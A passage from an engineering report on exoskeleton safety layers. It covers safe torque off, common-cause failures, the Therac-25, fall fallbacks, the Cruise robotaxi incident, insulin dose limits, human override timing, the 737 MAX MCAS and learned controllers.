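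The pulses reach the transistors through optocouplers, which carry a signal across an insulating gap as light. Safe torque off cuts the power to the optocouplers, so the processor's pulses no longer reach the transistors, whether or not the processor is working correctly. The magnetic field stops rotating and the motor produces no torque. A random electrical fault is very unlikely to restart the motor, because it would have to reproduce the whole pulse pattern.

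The function usually has two channels, one that blocks the three upper transistors and one that blocks the three lower ones. Current has to enter the motor through an upper transistor and leave through a lower one, so if one channel fails, the other still stops the motor.

DGUV also lists hazards that remain with safe torque off. As in any Category 0 stop, the motor coasts and a load may fall. The terminals may still carry a dangerous voltage, so a technician needs a separate switch to disconnect them before touching them. If two transistors fail in certain combinations, the motor can also jerk by up to half a turn. Half a turn would move the knee by about 1 degree through VariLeg's 160-to-1 gear but by 20 degrees through a 9-to-1 gear, so the designer of a lightly geared exoskeleton would have to allow for it.

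Removing torque requires no calculation, but enforcing a speed or position limit does. For such limits, DGUV describes drives with two processors, each with its own sensor and its own way of switching off the motor. The processors continually compare their data, and a mismatch counts as a fault. This catches a broken sensor or a failing chip, but not a design error that both processors share.

### Why a shut-off needs testing

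A broken shut-off channel can go unnoticed for a long time because the motor runs normally and, if the other channel still works, the emergency stop appears to work too. The drive therefore has to test each channel separately.

Aerotech's manual page *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* covers a drive that was still awaiting safety certification. Whenever someone triggers the stop, the drive checks that both channels have reached the safe state. If one has not, the drive will not run until a later test succeeds. For machines that rarely stop, the manual requires a deliberate test once a year for performance level d, and every three months or every day for level e, depending on the design. DGUV gives the same intervals and adds that the machine must not run if a test is overdue.

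Frequent testing makes a channel less likely to be broken when someone needs it. Suppose a channel breaks once in 50 years on average and someone tests it once a year. When it breaks, it stays broken for about half a year before the next test. It is therefore out of order for half a year in every 50, so it will fail about once in every 100 times that someone needs it. With monthly tests, the same hardware would fail about once in 1,200 times.

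The Aerotech manual also shows that a safety function can be weaker than its name suggests. The drive waits about half a second before it blocks the transistors, so that the ordinary software can bring the motor to a controlled stop. The manual warns users not to count this software stop as part of the safety function. If the software fails, the motor may keep running for that half-second, long enough for VariLeg's knee to bend by almost 60 degrees. Some drives also come with a plug that bypasses safe torque off, and the function gives no protection until the user removes it.

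### What independence is worth

Now suppose that an exoskeleton has two layers that each fail once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the layer has to act. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same occasion is the product of the two:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.

Now assume that 5 per cent of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a sensor that they share. These common-cause failures have a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The remaining 95 per cent are independent, so each layer fails on its own with a probability of 0.0095, and both happen to do so together with a probability of 0.0095² ≈ 0.00009. The total is:

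0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059, or about once in 1,700 demands.

The two layers now fail together almost six times as often, and about 85 per cent of those failures come from the shared cause. The table extends the calculation to a third layer that also fails once in 100 demands, assuming that the shared cause makes all three fail.

| Failures with a shared cause | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
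|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the layers are fully independent, adding a third makes the machine a hundred times safer. If the shared portion is 5 per cent, a third layer adds very little safety, and the designer would do better to keep two layers and reduce the shared portion to 1 per cent. These percentages are illustrative. The true figure for an exoskeleton is hard to measure because double failures are rare and each device is different.

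Sensors are an obvious candidate for a shared cause of failure. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* (Massardi, Pinto-Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 65 people, most of whom research or develop exoskeletons, about the hazards they had experienced. Of the 63 who answered the question about unintended motion, 30 had encountered it at least several times a year. Faulty sensor readings were the most commonly chosen cause, selected by 55 per cent of respondents. Twelve people rated the consequences as severe, meaning that someone needed medical treatment and could not continue. These are recollections about many different devices, not failure rates, but they suggest that designers should expect sensors to fail.

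LOPER's three angle thresholds could all fail together if they use the same position sensor. Van der Kooij and colleagues do not say whether the thresholds use separate ones. If a shared sensor sticks at 1 radian, the rod can swing past every threshold while the reading stays within bounds. The emergency buttons would still work, since they do not depend on the angle.

VariLeg's end stops are more clearly independent of its software limits, because a piece of metal needs no sensor, program or battery. But both layers limit the angle of the machine's hinge, and a badly fitted exoskeleton can load the wearer's knee while its hinge is well within range, as described in the previous section. Both layers would also allow too much movement if the engineers had overestimated how far a particular wearer's knee can bend.

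### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a manufacturer removing an independent layer of protection comes from radiation therapy. The Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

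The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. To produce X-rays, it fired a beam with about 100 times as much current into a target, and a filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

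Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this on an earlier model, the Therac-20. An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met, and here it blocked the beam until the equipment was in position. The Therac-20's hardware could work without its computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections and left much of the checking to software.

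In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program detected changes only during the first part of that time. One part of the program positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the settings for the X-ray beam. The patient should have received 180 rads of absorbed radiation, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months later from complications of the overdose. A second patient at the hospital died after the same error occurred in April.

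The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use a Therac-20 kept blowing its fuses, sometimes three times a week. After the Texas accidents, a physicist at the university found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries triggered the error. The error that had killed patients on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance here because hardware circuits prevented the beam from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways as well, but this is still an unusually clear example of what an independent layer can do.

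The dose monitor on the Therac-25 could have served as another layer, but the overdose was so intense that it overwhelmed the sensors, which then gave readings that were too low. In the first Texas accident, the display showed 6 units when 202 had been prescribed. This was a common-cause failure, because the event that the monitor needed to detect also disabled it.

Frequent false alarms also made the operators a weaker layer of protection. At one clinic, the machine reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. It often only paused, and the operator could continue by pressing one key. The operator in Texas did so after the first overdose, as she had many times before without harm. LOPER's engineers avoided unnecessary stops for the sake of their experiment, but the Therac-25 shows that such stops can also be dangerous, because people learn to ignore them.

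AECL's calculations made matters worse. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a turntable switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner suspect that someone multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks. That calculation is meaningless if one programming error can bypass all of them. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed a strange burn, the hospital's physicist ruled out a malfunction partly because of the claimed safety improvement.

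AECL first tried to correct the individual software errors. In early 1987, after a second overdose in Yakima revealed another error, the FDA concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. The final repairs included an independent sensor for the turntable and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high. An FDA official explained that testing was unlikely to uncover every error that depended on an operator's exact timing. The Texas hospital had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident.

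Thirty years later, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, wrote that manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and other dangerous systems were still replacing hardware protection with software, and that software often controlled the hardware that remained. She argued that nobody can judge whether a program is safe without considering the machine it runs on, since the same code was harmless in the Therac-20.

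Leveson also believes that almost all software-related accidents result from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Hardware interlocks can't solve this in general, because an interlock only prevents a condition that someone has thought of and found a way to detect. It is easy to build a circuit that detects a strong beam without its target, or a knee that bends too far. It is much harder to build a simple circuit that recognises when a wearer is about to fall, and on VariLeg the people walking alongside had to do that.

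## When is stopping itself dangerous?

A bench drill is safe once its motor stops, but the VariLeg exoskeleton collapses when its motors lose power, and staff have to lower it by hand. Schrade and colleagues report that it weighs 35 kilograms and their heavier user weighed 85, so the helpers had to be ready to take 120 kilograms between them. If nothing slowed the fall, a wearer's hips would drop 90 centimetres in 0.43 seconds and hit the floor at about 4 metres per second. Friction in the gears makes a real collapse slower, but the emergency stop still protects a standing wearer only if someone is close enough to take the weight.

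### A machine that has to keep balancing

Atalante X, a rehabilitation exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft, walks without crutches. Its motors drive twelve separate movements of the hips, knees and ankles, and its controller keeps the machine and wearer upright. This makes walking possible for people with injuries high in the spine, who may be unable to hold crutches. They may also be unable to break a fall with their arms.

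In April 2025, Wandercraft began a recall of its Atalante X exoskeleton because the device could lose its balance sideways and cause the patient to fall. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025), the recall covered three devices, in Pennsylvania and New York. The clinics could keep using them, but only with a certified operator who kept at least one hand on the handles throughout the session. Wandercraft also promised more training and instructions.

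The operator's hand should already be on the handle, because the force needed to stop a fall grows quickly. Suppose the machine and wearer together weigh 150 kilograms, with their centre of mass 1 metre above the floor, and they have tilted 2 degrees past the point of balance. An operator pushing at that height needs about 50 newtons to hold them there. If nobody intervenes, the tilt accelerates and reaches 20 degrees after about one second. Holding the weight then takes 500 newtons, and stopping the movement takes more.

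The FDA gave the cause as "use error", though it can revise that finding until the recall closes. The finding attributes the problem to the operator, but the remedy also shows how much the machine depends on its operator. Cutting the power would not have prevented the fall, and freezing the joints would only have made the exoskeleton rigid as it toppled.

In October 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a newer version for a wider range of patients, on condition that clinics use it with a separate safety system. The previous version required a safety rail. The clearance summary lists this equipment as the fail-safe feature, so protection against falls comes from outside the exoskeleton. No serious adverse events occurred among the 51 patients in the new studies behind the clearance, but that is too few patients to rule out a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

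### Lock, hold or lower

Exoskeletons that rely on crutches have more options. FDA slides on three early models, ReWalk, Indego and Ekso, list a fail-safe mode for loss of balance or malfunction as a common feature. The best mode depends on which parts still work.

EksoNR, a later Ekso model, locks the knees and frees the hips when the power fails. The FDA compares the result to ordinary leg braces. A designer can build such a lock with a spring that pushes a brake closed and an electromagnet that holds it open. When the current stops, the spring closes the brake without a battery, a sensor or any software, so the lock doesn't depend on the controller. But it closes whatever position the leg is in. If the power fails mid-step, one knee may lock while bent, leaving the wearer on the other leg and the crutches. EksoNR is only for patients with good strength in one or both arms, depending on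 their condition.

Another option is to brake the joints and hold them in position with the motors, as in a Category 2 stop. This works at any angle and can keep the wearer standing until help arrives. But it needs the battery, the motor drives, the angle sensors and the low-level controller, so it can't be relied on if any of them fails. A faulty sensor could even make the controller drive the knee towards the wrong angle. A self-balancing exoskeleton also needs its balance software to keep running, because holding the joints still is not enough.

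The third approach is to let the wearer down slowly. ReWalk has a "Graceful Collapse" feature for power failures, according to a copy of the clearance file from the consultancy Innolitics (*K200032*). A US patent (USPTO, 2025) covers controlled collapse after a power, electrical, software or mechanical fault. Its classification codes include one for braking a motor by short-circuiting it or connecting it to a resistor.

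This kind of braking needs no battery. As the wearer sinks, the bending knee turns the motor, which acts as a generator. If a switch has connected the motor's terminals to each other, a current flows and opposes the motion. The braking torque at the joint is:

T = (N²k² / R) × ω

- **N** is the gear ratio.
- **k** is the motor's torque constant, in newton metres per ampere.
- **R** is the resistance of the circuit, in ohms.
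- **ω** is the speed of the joint, in radians per second.

VariLeg's motors can serve as an example, although VariLeg does not have this feature. The gear ratio is 160 and the torque constant is 0.109 newton metres per ampere. With an assumed resistance of 1 ohm, the braking torque in newton metres is about 304 times the joint speed in radians per second. If the wearer's weight puts 60 newton metres on each knee, the knee bends at 60 / 304, or about 0.2 radians (11 degrees) per second, and takes about eight seconds to bend 90 degrees.

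The brake needs an intact motor and gear, which it shares with the normal drive, so a broken gear disables both. It also needs a switch to close. A power failure can close the switch automatically, but after a software fault, a watchdog timer or a person has to trigger it. The wearer also has to stay balanced during the eight seconds of lowering, and an unsupported body can topple in one second. Controlled lowering therefore depends on crutches or a companion even when the brake works.

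A designer can also add a backup controller that takes over when the main one fails. Unlike a brake, it can take actions such as finishing the step and sitting the wearer down. But it needs power, sensors, working motors and a reliable way to decide when to take over. The two controllers should not share sensors or code, because a single fault could then disable both. Self-driving cars use such backups because stopping abruptly in traffic can also be dangerous.

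### A car that stopped and then moved

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. Its cars were built to choose a fallback according to how much of the driving system still worked. Cruise (2024) describes five levels of degradation, the last three of which end the trip:

| Remaining capability | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Reduced performance | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
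| Main driving system partly lost | Switch to the secondary system, slow down gradually and steer clear of places such as intersections |
| Main driving system completely lost | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The car attempts less as it loses capability. This is sensible for a broken car on an ordinary road, but a car with no faults can also misjudge its surroundings.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at 30 kilometres per hour and ran over her with one wheel. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

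Cruise commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed. After a collision, the software either made an emergency stop or pulled the car over, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. It inferred the side from the object's last tracked position. The car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software wrongly recorded a side impact. It treated this as less serious and pulled the car over.

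The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would have investigated before driving on.

A check on the wheels eventually stopped the car. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement, so one wheel turned more than the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that it could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The wheel check helped because it did not depend on the sensors that had lost track of her.

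The industry calls the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff, even if it blocks the road.

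A stopped car can have good reason to move promptly. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic and obstructed emergency services, and Koopman suspects that public criticism of this influenced the design. A car that stops on a railway crossing also needs to move off it. But waiting a few seconds on a city street does little harm compared with what the car did here. Emergency crews later asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

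Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software and describes an update that changed the response so that the car would have stayed stationary. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles at the time of the accident. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance is between 5 and 40 per cent, so road testing could easily have missed the problem.

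Cruise paid for the inquiry and heavily redacted the technical analysis. Koopman advises readers to assume the inquiry shows the company in the best possible light. The finding about the second movement is still credible because it places the fault in Cruise's own software and matches the reason for the recall.

### A dose that nobody can take back

The exoskeleton and the car can stop pushing, but an automated insulin pump can't undo a dose it has delivered. A person with diabetes wears the pump all day. A sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, a controller calculates a dose every few minutes, and the pump delivers it through a thin tube. Switching off the pump prevents further doses, but the insulin already in the body keeps working for hours.

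Suppose a faulty sensor reads too high, and the controller makes the pump deliver an extra half unit of insulin every five minutes. After an hour, the person has received 6 extra units. Assume each unit lowers blood glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, spread evenly over four hours, and that the person started at 8. By then, only an eighth of the extra insulin has acted. Blood glucose is about 6, a healthy value, so a finger-prick test at that moment would show nothing wrong.

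Now someone notices the fault and stops the pump. The 5.25 extra units still to act could lower glucose by another 13 millimoles per litre, about twice the amount left in the blood. Stopping the pump offsets some of this excess because it also withholds the background insulin the person normally needs, say 1 unit an hour. Even so, glucose would fall below 3.9, a common threshold for low blood sugar, after about 40 minutes, and below 3 in less than an hour. The person also needs to eat sugar. These figures ignore the body's own defences, but they show how a stop can come too late while every measurement still looks normal.

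A limit on each dose would not have helped, because each dose was only half a unit. The limit has to apply to the total insulin still active in the body, which engineers call insulin on board. The safety layer calculates this by multiplying each past dose by the fraction that has not yet acted and adding the results. In this example, half of a dose remains after two hours and none after four. If the layer allowed at most 1.5 extra units on board, it would block the fourth dose. If the pump then stopped, the remaining insulin would lower the person's glucose by at most 3.75 millimoles per litre, from 8 to just over 4.

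That cap limits the harm that can still occur after someone stops the pump, but not the harm a persistent fault can do overnight, because the layer permits new doses as the old ones wear off. In the example, a controller that kept topping up to the cap would deliver about 0.75 extra units of insulin an hour, lowering glucose by almost 2 millimoles per litre each hour. The designer therefore needs a second limit on the total dose over a longer period, or an independent glucose check.

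The layer also needs a reliable record of past doses. If a restart erases it, the calculated amount drops to zero and the pump may deliver a second full allowance. An injection from a separate insulin pen is missing from the record unless the person enters it. Leaving the pump off is not safe for long, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after many hours without insulin. The wearer needs to find another source of insulin before then.

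### Four questions about any stop

Before relying on a stop, a designer can ask four questions:

1. Is there a safe state?
2. Can the machine reach it from every operating state?
3. How long does that take?
4. What must keep working in the meantime?

The answer to the first question should include how long the state stays safe and for whom. A humanoid robot may fall when someone switches it off, and a power plant that disconnects to protect its equipment can endanger the grid.

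If a machine cannot stop safely in some operating states, the simplest solution is to keep it out of them. ReWalk, EksoNR and Atalante X are unsuitable for climbing stairs, according to their clearance files. A slow collapse that is harmless on a level floor could cause the user to fall down a staircase. Eve, Wandercraft's self-balancing exoskeleton for personal use, received clearance in August 2026 under similar restrictions. Wandercraft (2026) describes it as suitable for level surfaces indoors and in adjoining areas such as patios, with a specially trained companion supervising.

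Engineers can look for missed states by stopping the machine at unexpected moments. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing an industrial robot's authorisation at random points in a task and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan for ending the action. If 2 per cent of a machine's working cycle has no safe exit, 150 random stops still have about a 5 per cent chance of missing that part. Engineers therefore also need to deliberately test brief but critical moments, such as when all the weight is on one leg.

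The system has to reach the safe state before someone gets hurt. In that time it must detect the problem, start the response and complete it. In the Cruise accident, three seconds passed between the car's detection of the wheel fault and its final stop. A self-balancing exoskeleton might have only one second for all three steps.

Every part that must work during the stop belongs to the safety function, so its failure rate is added to the total. If the parts that cut an exoskeleton's power have a combined rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, they meet performance level d. But if the machine must first sit the wearer down using its ordinary controller, and that controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the total rises to 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The stop then meets only level a, the lowest.

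## Can a person override the machine in time?

An exoskeleton's wearer can override its controller by pushing back against the motors or pressing a button, and an attendant can also step in. These overrides help only if someone notices the problem and responds before the machine does harm.

### Pushing back, pressing a button, stepping in

A wearer can overpower a machine that is weak enough. *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a hip exoskeleton for people who can already walk. A neural network estimates the torque at the wearer's hip, and the motor adds a fifth of that, up to 18 newton metres. Healthy hip muscles can produce well over 100 newton metres, so the wearer would normally overpower the motor even if the network's estimate were badly wrong.

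The wearer also has to turn the motor backwards through its gear, which multiplies the motor's inertia (its resistance to being accelerated) by the square of the gear ratio. Suppose the spinning part of a motor has an inertia of 0.0003 kilogram square metres. VariLeg's 160-to-1 gear would raise the inertia the wearer feels to 0.0003 × 160², or 7.7, about 20 times that of a lower leg swinging from the knee. A 9-to-1 gear would raise it to only 0.024, which the wearer would hardly notice.

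VariLeg's knee spring lets the leg move up to 20 degrees from the position set by the motor. At the stiffness Schrade and colleagues used in training, pushing the knee 5 degrees from that position takes about 27 newton metres. Many people could push that hard, but VariLeg's paralysed wearers could not. People who depend heavily on the machine are less able to overpower its motors.

Wearers who can't push back can still give commands. VariLeg wearers can pause the movement at any time with a button on the crutch. The controller waits for a new press after every step, so the exoskeleton should never walk on while the wearer is distracted. With a stricter control, the hold-to-run switch, the machine moves only while someone keeps the switch pressed. This protects a person who faints, but a startled person may clench their hand instead of opening it. Industrial robots therefore often have a three-position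 switch that stops the robot when the operator lets go or squeezes hard. On a crutch handle, such a switch might stop the exoskeleton whenever the wearer grips tightly to keep their balance.

Commands can also fail to arrive. In *Questionnaire results of user experiences with wearable exoskeletons*, wearers mentioned technical problems with the wristband they used as a remote control. A pause button that relies on the controller's software won't work if the program freezes, so the emergency stop has its own circuit.

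During VariLeg's training sessions, two helpers walked beside the wearer while a third person monitored the exoskeleton and could stop it remotely. The third person could also trigger steps, so two people could command the same pair of legs. Massardi and colleagues note that a standard for rehabilitation robots lists unintended movement from such shared control as a hazard.

Unlike an attendant, a tether needs no time to react. The review *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes a study in which programming errors in the exoskeleton made two participants fall three times in total. An overhead tether caught them.

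### How far a joint moves before a button works

The hip exoskeleton tested by An and colleagues responds to a new sensor reading in about 40 milliseconds, 10 for the neural network and 30 for smoothing the signal. The motor then takes a few milliseconds to build up torque. A person expecting a signal takes about a quarter of a second to press a button, but someone who is surprised and has to work out what is happening may need a second or much longer.

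The distance a joint travels before it stops is:

d = ω × (t₁ + t₂ + ½t₃)

- **ω** is the speed of the joint, in degrees per second.
- **t₁** is the time the person takes to react.
- **t₂** is the time the electronics take to respond.
- **t₃** is the time the motor takes to brake. It counts half because the average speed during even braking is half the initial speed.

VariLeg's knee can turn at 117 degrees per second. We assume the electronics respond in 0.02 seconds, or two cycles of its controller, and that braking takes 0.1 seconds.

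| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Travel at 117°/s | Travel at 20°/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | none | 8° | 1° |
| Person ready to press | 0.25 s | 37° | 6° |
| Person taken by surprise | 1 s | 125° | 21° |

A knee bends roughly 140 degrees, so at full speed a surprised person would press the button when the movement was nearly over. A helper who has to reach for the emergency button on the exoskeleton's back would need even longer.

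The formula also gives the highest speed at which a button would be enough. If the knee is 5 degrees from its limit and the person is ready to press, the speed must not exceed 5 / 0.32, or about 16 degrees per second. At that speed, bending the knee by 60 degrees and straightening it again would take almost eight seconds, which is too slow for practical walking.

Slowing the controller would also remove some of its benefits. *More isn't always better* cites evidence that an ankle exoskeleton has to act faster than its wearer to help them recover their balance. An exoskeleton that acts this fast applies torque before the wearer can override it.

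### What wearers notice

*A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* reports that a hip exoskeleton worn by healthy people mistimed its torque in less than 1 per cent of steps. Wearers mostly did not notice when the torque that extends the hip switched off too early or too late. They felt a small disturbance when the torque that swings the leg forward came too early. The largest disturbance, a mild misstep, occurred when that torque came late or not at all, because they had come to rely on it. An override that suddenly removes the torque mid-step could have the same effect.

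An and colleagues delayed the exoskeleton's torque by 40 to 320 milliseconds while eight healthy adults walked on a treadmill. In pilot tests on level ground, people reported discomfort only at delays above 320 milliseconds. But the longer the delay, the less the exoskeleton relieved the hip. The wearers' energy use showed no clear trend with delay, so they would not necessarily have noticed the delay through discomfort or obvious exertion. Each delay stayed the same for six minutes, which gave them time to adapt. A sudden delay might be easier to notice and harder to cope with.

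Other experiments tested torque during a loss of balance. In *More isn't always better*, the floor moved 15 centimetres backwards under people wearing ankle exoskeletons. With 15 newton metres of torque, everyone's body swayed less, by 7 per cent on average. With 30 newton metres, the average reduction was 9 per cent, but the results varied so much that it was not statistically significant. One person's centre of mass moved 2.6 centimetres less than without torque, and another's moved 1.2 centimetres further. *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability* (2026) found that during a slip, hip torque could steady or destabilise the wearer, depending on the combination of its strength and duration. A wearer has no time during a slip to judge whether the torque is helping. The best duration was close to that of the whole disturbed stride, longer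 than the researchers had expected.

People without sensation in their legs may not notice even a serious injury. In *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation*, 40 people with spinal cord injuries tried two exoskeletons and a set of unpowered braces. One participant broke a heel bone. Late in the afternoon he noticed that his left calf was warmer than the right, and that evening, while washing, he saw that the ankle was blue and swollen. The researchers could not establish when the bone had broken or which device he had been using. Another participant developed pressure sores on both heels from stiff new shoes that were too small, which a person with normal sensation would have taken off.

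For such injuries, inspection has to replace an override. In their first session, VariLeg's users sat in the exoskeleton for 20 minutes, and the staff then checked their skin for pressure marks. The checks continued after every session, and users also examined their skin at home with help from a spouse or medical staff. Inspection can catch a pressure mark before it becomes a wound, but it can only find a fracture after the bone has broken.

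### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show that people can fail to override a machine even when they have several minutes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both planes, which were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

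MCAS was conventional software that followed a fixed rule, not a learned one. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US transport accident investigators, explains that MCAS could act when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It took the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high.

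Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. Flight tests at low speed suggested that this was too little, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. The limit applied to each activation, not to the total, so two activations without a correction were enough to reach the end of the range. A limit on each insulin dose has the same weakness if the pump can keep repeating the dose.

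The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations. They also pulled on the control column, eventually with more than 450 newtons of force. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back had interrupted an automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled this interruption for MCAS because it would have prevented MCAS from working.

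Another pair of switches could disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. A crew had used them the day before, when the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault. According to a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew what to do. Like an exoskeleton's attendant, he could watch without having to operate the controls. Even so, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know they had been used.

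The Ethiopian crew apparently did use these switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where it was, so the pilots still had to pull hard to keep the nose up. The flight data suggest that they had reconnected the motor by about half a minute before the impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down again. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how opposing MCAS became harder and eventually impossible.

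In its safety assessment, Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and correct it immediately. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving only the stabiliser. It had not simulated a faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots on those flights had to find the cause among several simultaneous alarms, and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

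Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. House committee staff found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing had known this since 2012, according to CBS News, and later acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

The Lion Air captain reacted quickly, pulling back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but this natural response didn't remove the cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect a crew's response. Poor maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash, and critics questioned the pilots' ability. But the captain had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and if a design requires an unusually quick diagnosis, some crew will eventually fail to make it in time.

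AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that after the first Max crash, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, judged that 99 of 100 crews would respond successfully within ten seconds. The agency still projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the Max's service life if Boeing did not correct the problem. Crews across a large fleet will need an override many times, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 can lead to multiple crashes.

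### What a person can and cannot cover

A designer can rely on an override only if someone will notice the hazard, has time to work out the right response, and can still undo the effect. For an exoskeleton, that gives roughly the following division:

| Hazard | Can a person override in time? | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong walking mode, or a step towards an obstacle | Usually, at low speed | Pause button, one step per press |
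| Sudden torque, or a joint close to its limit | No | Automatic limits and end stops |
| Loss of balance | Only if an attendant is already in position | Tether or safety rail |
| Pressure on skin without sensation | No, because the wearer cannot feel it | Limits on pressure and duration, skin checks |
| Repeated small errors | Not reliably | Limit on the total effect |

The MCAS crashes also suggest that once a person overrides an automatic function, it should stay off until someone deliberately turns it on again. Otherwise the person may have to override it every few seconds, and failing to do so even once could cause an accident. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event. Boeing also limited its total effect so that the pilots can always counter it with the control column alone.

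Learned controllers are harder to override because their behavior is harder for a person to predict. Even so, a person can respond to dangers that no automatic limit covers. For example, a therapist who sees a patient turn pale can pause the session even if no sensor has registered a problem, and a few seconds' delay matters little in that situation.

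## Can a non-learned safety layer guard a learned controller?

A sudden torque can bend a joint too far before anyone presses the stop button, so protection has to be automatic. For a programmed gait, engineers can inspect the stored curves and set the automatic limits to match. A neural network has no stored curves to inspect, so its safety layer has to work whatever command comes next.

### Learned controllers on exoskeletons

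Some research exoskeletons already use learned controllers. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to control a hip exoskeleton without any trials on people. Training ran for about eight hours on a simulated body with 208 muscles that walked, ran and climbed stairs in the device. The network was rewarded for reducing muscle effort and keeping the body balanced. The researchers also varied the simulated device's mass, friction and delays so the network would cope with differences between simulation and reality.

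They then copied the network unchanged to a real exoskeleton. Healthy people wearing it used 24.3 per cent less energy when walking, 13.1 per cent less when running and 15.4 per cent less when climbing stairs than they did with no device. Eight people took part in each test.

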